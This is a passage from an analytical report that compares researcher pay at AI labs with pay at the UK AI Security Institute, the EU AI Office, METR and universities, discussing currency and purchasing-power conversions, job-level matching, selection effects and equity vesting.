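The simplest method is to use market exchange rates. The Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2026) gives averages of $1.3383 per pound and $1.1423 per euro for July 2026, just before AISI and METR published the ranges used here. By early December, the pound had fallen to a 12-month low just above $1.30, according to Currency News UK's *Pound Sterling to Dollar Forecast* (2026). Currency News UK's *British Pound to Euro Forecast* (2026) put the pound at about €1.199, which implies a euro worth around $1.08. Exchange rate changes alone therefore reduced the dollar value of AISI's pay by 3% and the European Commission's by 5% in four months.

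Purchasing-power rates avoid these swings by comparing what money buys in each country. Our World in Data's *GDP price levels relative to the US* (2026) explains that the basket of goods and services being compared covers the whole economy, so it differs from what any one household buys. The OECD's *Comparing apples with apples* (2025) recommends these rates for comparing macroeconomic indicators such as GDP. They are a rougher guide to the value of one researcher's salary.

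For Belgium, HistorySaid's *Belgium PPP Conversion Factor 2020s*, which republishes World Bank data, gives €0.70 per dollar in 2025, or about $1.43 per euro. For Britain, Knoema's *Purchasing power parity conversion factor for gross domestic product* gives £0.7 per dollar for 2024, but this is rounded to one decimal place, so the unrounded figure could be anywhere from $1.33 to $1.54 per pound.

British GDP per person gives a finer estimate. It was $62,009 in 2024 at purchasing-power rates, according to HistorySaid's *United Kingdom GDP per Capita PPP*, and $53,191 at market rates, according to CEIC's *United Kingdom GDP per Capita*. The first number is 16.6% higher. Since the pound averaged about $1.28 that year, the purchasing-power rate was:

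**$1.28 × (62,009 ÷ 53,191) ≈ $1.49 per pound**

Purchasing-power rates are national averages, but most of the lab jobs are in an expensive part of the US. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) publishes regional price levels, with the national average set at 100. The San Francisco area, which includes Berkeley, was at 115.6 in 2024, according to *Regional Price Parities* (2026) in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. Housing accounts for much of the difference. FRED's housing index for the area was 215 in 2017, more than twice the national level.

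A third method compares cities directly. The EU adjusts its employees' pay so that it buys about the same wherever they work. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025) equates €1 spent in Brussels in July 2025 with £0.8912 in the UK, where the EU has its delegation in London, and with $1.162 in San Francisco. Dividing the dollar figure by the pound figure gives $1.30 per pound, close to the market rate.

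The same document contains the salary scale for contract agents, who include technology specialists at the AI Office. An agent at the first step of grade 16 earns €6,445 a month, or €89,709 a year with the 16% expatriation allowance. The table compares the annual figure and AISI's midpoint of £120,000 with the lab's $397,500 base salary, excluding pensions and equity.

| Conversion method | AISI, £120,000 | Lab ÷ AISI | AI Office, €89,709 | Lab ÷ AI Office |
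|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Market rate, July 2026 | $161,000 | 2.5 | $102,000 | 3.9 |
| Market rate, early December 2026 | $156,000 | 2.5 | $97,000 | 4.1 |
| National purchasing power | $179,000 | 2.2 | $128,000 | 3.1 |
| National purchasing power, Bay Area prices | $207,000 | 1.9 | $148,000 | 2.7 |
| EU city comparison | $156,000 | 2.5 | $104,000 | 3.8 |

The fourth row almost certainly understates the gap. It adjusts for high prices in the Bay Area but uses average British and Belgian prices for London and Brussels. If London were also 15.6% more expensive than the rest of Britain, the two adjustments would cancel and the ratio would return to 2.2.

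The EU comparison probably leaves out rent. It uses the same conversion rate for San Francisco and Washington, even though their rents are very different, and the EU usually pays for the housing of staff it posts abroad. If rent is left out, the comparison understates the cost of living for someone who pays their own rent in San Francisco.

The Commission's figures for Britain also differ, at 104.5 for current staff and 123.0 for pensioners, with Brussels at 100. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, has separate manuals for calculating adjustments inside and outside the EU, so a difference in method could explain this. Using 123.0 for London and leaving San Francisco unchanged would raise the ratio of the lab's pay to AISI's from 2.5 to 3.0. But if only the pensioners' figure includes rent, the comparison would count rent in London and not in San Francisco.

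Living costs also differ within the US. An associate professor in a town with average prices would need about $216,000 in the Bay Area to match the $187,000 in pay and pension used above. With this adjustment, the lab's total compensation is 4.6 times the professor's, down from 5.3 times. The adjustment doesn't apply to a professor at Berkeley, who already pays Bay Area prices.

Across all these methods, including the pensioners' figure, the lab's total compensation is between 4.2 and 6.5 times AISI's. Halving or doubling the equity moves the ratio between 3.7 and 8.6, so the choice of exchange rate affects it less than the value of the shares does. None of the conversions accounts for differences in tax.

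### Matching the jobs

All of these ratios assume that an associate professor, a Level 5 or 6 researcher at AISI and a Level 4 or 5 researcher at OpenAI are at similar career stages, which nobody has established. Levels.fyi matches levels between technology companies, but no comparable guide covers universities and civil services.

Choosing a different grade changes the ratio about as much as choosing a different exchange rate. OpenAI's base salary is 3.3 times the midpoint of AISI's Level 4 and 2.0 times the salary at Level 7. At the midpoint between no summer pay and three months of it, the lab pays 2.6 times as much as a university pays an assistant professor and 1.7 times as much as it pays a full professor. But a 45-year-old full professor might well join a lab above level 5, so 1.7 could be too low for that person. Matching people by years since their PhD would be better than matching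 them by title, but few of the pay sources include that information.

Pay also depends on the type of work. In June 2026, METR advertised a job for an infrastructure engineer, who would run the cloud systems behind its tests, at $285,548 to $428,581. The minimum was the same as for its general technical staff, but the maximum was 15% lower, even though the engineer needed at least eight years of experience. In 2024, by contrast, the midpoint of METR's range for research engineers was 15% above the midpoint for research scientists. Neither engineers nor scientists are consistently paid more, even at one nonprofit, so comparing a lab's engineers with a university's scientists could overstate or understate the gap.

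The lower end of the lab total in the table is based on software engineers' pay because their reports list salary and equity separately, while Epoch AI's estimate is for researchers. At OpenAI the two figures are only about 10% apart, but this may not be true at other labs.

Average salaries by location can hide differences between jobs. Thinknum, a company that sells business data, reports in *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security* that OpenAI's average salary is $337,777 in Seattle, 29% higher than the $262,500 average in Washington. Thinknum attributes Washington's lower average to a larger share of policy and governance work, so a researcher who moved there from Seattle would not necessarily take a pay cut. Thinknum also argues that OpenAI pays a premium for safety talent, but OpenAI's postings for safety and other research jobs had almost identical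 salary ranges until August 2026.

### Matching the people

Even if the jobs were identical, the people in them would differ. As with academics who move to industry, part of the gap may reflect who the labs hire. People who accept a nonprofit or government offer may also care more about the mission, independence or job security, or have less need for money.

Accepting lower pay does not imply lower ability. Some of METR's staff could probably get a lab job, and the difference between METR's pay and a lab's offer is close to the pay they give up by staying. Others may have applied to a lab and been rejected, so a lab's average pay doesn't measure what they gave up.

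An invented example shows how selection affects the averages. Suppose a nonprofit's researchers earn $400,000 on average and a lab's earn $1,000,000. If the nonprofit's researchers all moved to the lab, it would pay them $800,000 on average, because they have less experience of training large models. The $600,000 difference then has two parts:

**$600,000 = ($800,000 − $400,000) + ($1,000,000 − $800,000)**

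The first part, $400,000, is the average raise the nonprofit's researchers would get by moving to the lab. The other $200,000 is a difference between the two groups that would remain if they all worked at the lab. The lab's average pay is 2.5 times the nonprofit's, but the nonprofit's researchers would only double their pay by moving. If the lab would instead pay them $1.2 million because they were in greater demand than its existing staff, the averages would understate their raise.

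The $800,000 is what people would earn in jobs they do not have, so pay surveys and job advertisements cannot measure it. Studies that follow the same people as they change employers come closer to measuring it. Akcigit and colleagues did this with academics who moved to industry.

### Moving in and moving out

The raise for joining a lab can also differ greatly from the pay cut for leaving one, because of when each person received their shares. At the midpoints used here, a METR researcher who joined a lab today would go from about $426,000 to $1.0 million a year, a gain of $574,000.

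A year's worth of shares for someone who joined Anthropic in September 2025 could have been worth $2.2 million when trading opened in November 2026. If that person also had a $400,000 base salary and left for a midpoint salary at METR, giving up their unvested shares, they would lose up to about $2.2 million a year in total compensation at that share price. That is almost four times what the METR researcher would gain by moving the other way.

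The cost of leaving also changes over time, because employees keep the shares that have already vested. Once the original grant has fully vested, the pay cut depends on any newer grants, which the company would have made at higher share prices. An employee whose only grant had fully vested would keep all the gains on it and give up little or no base salary by moving to METR.
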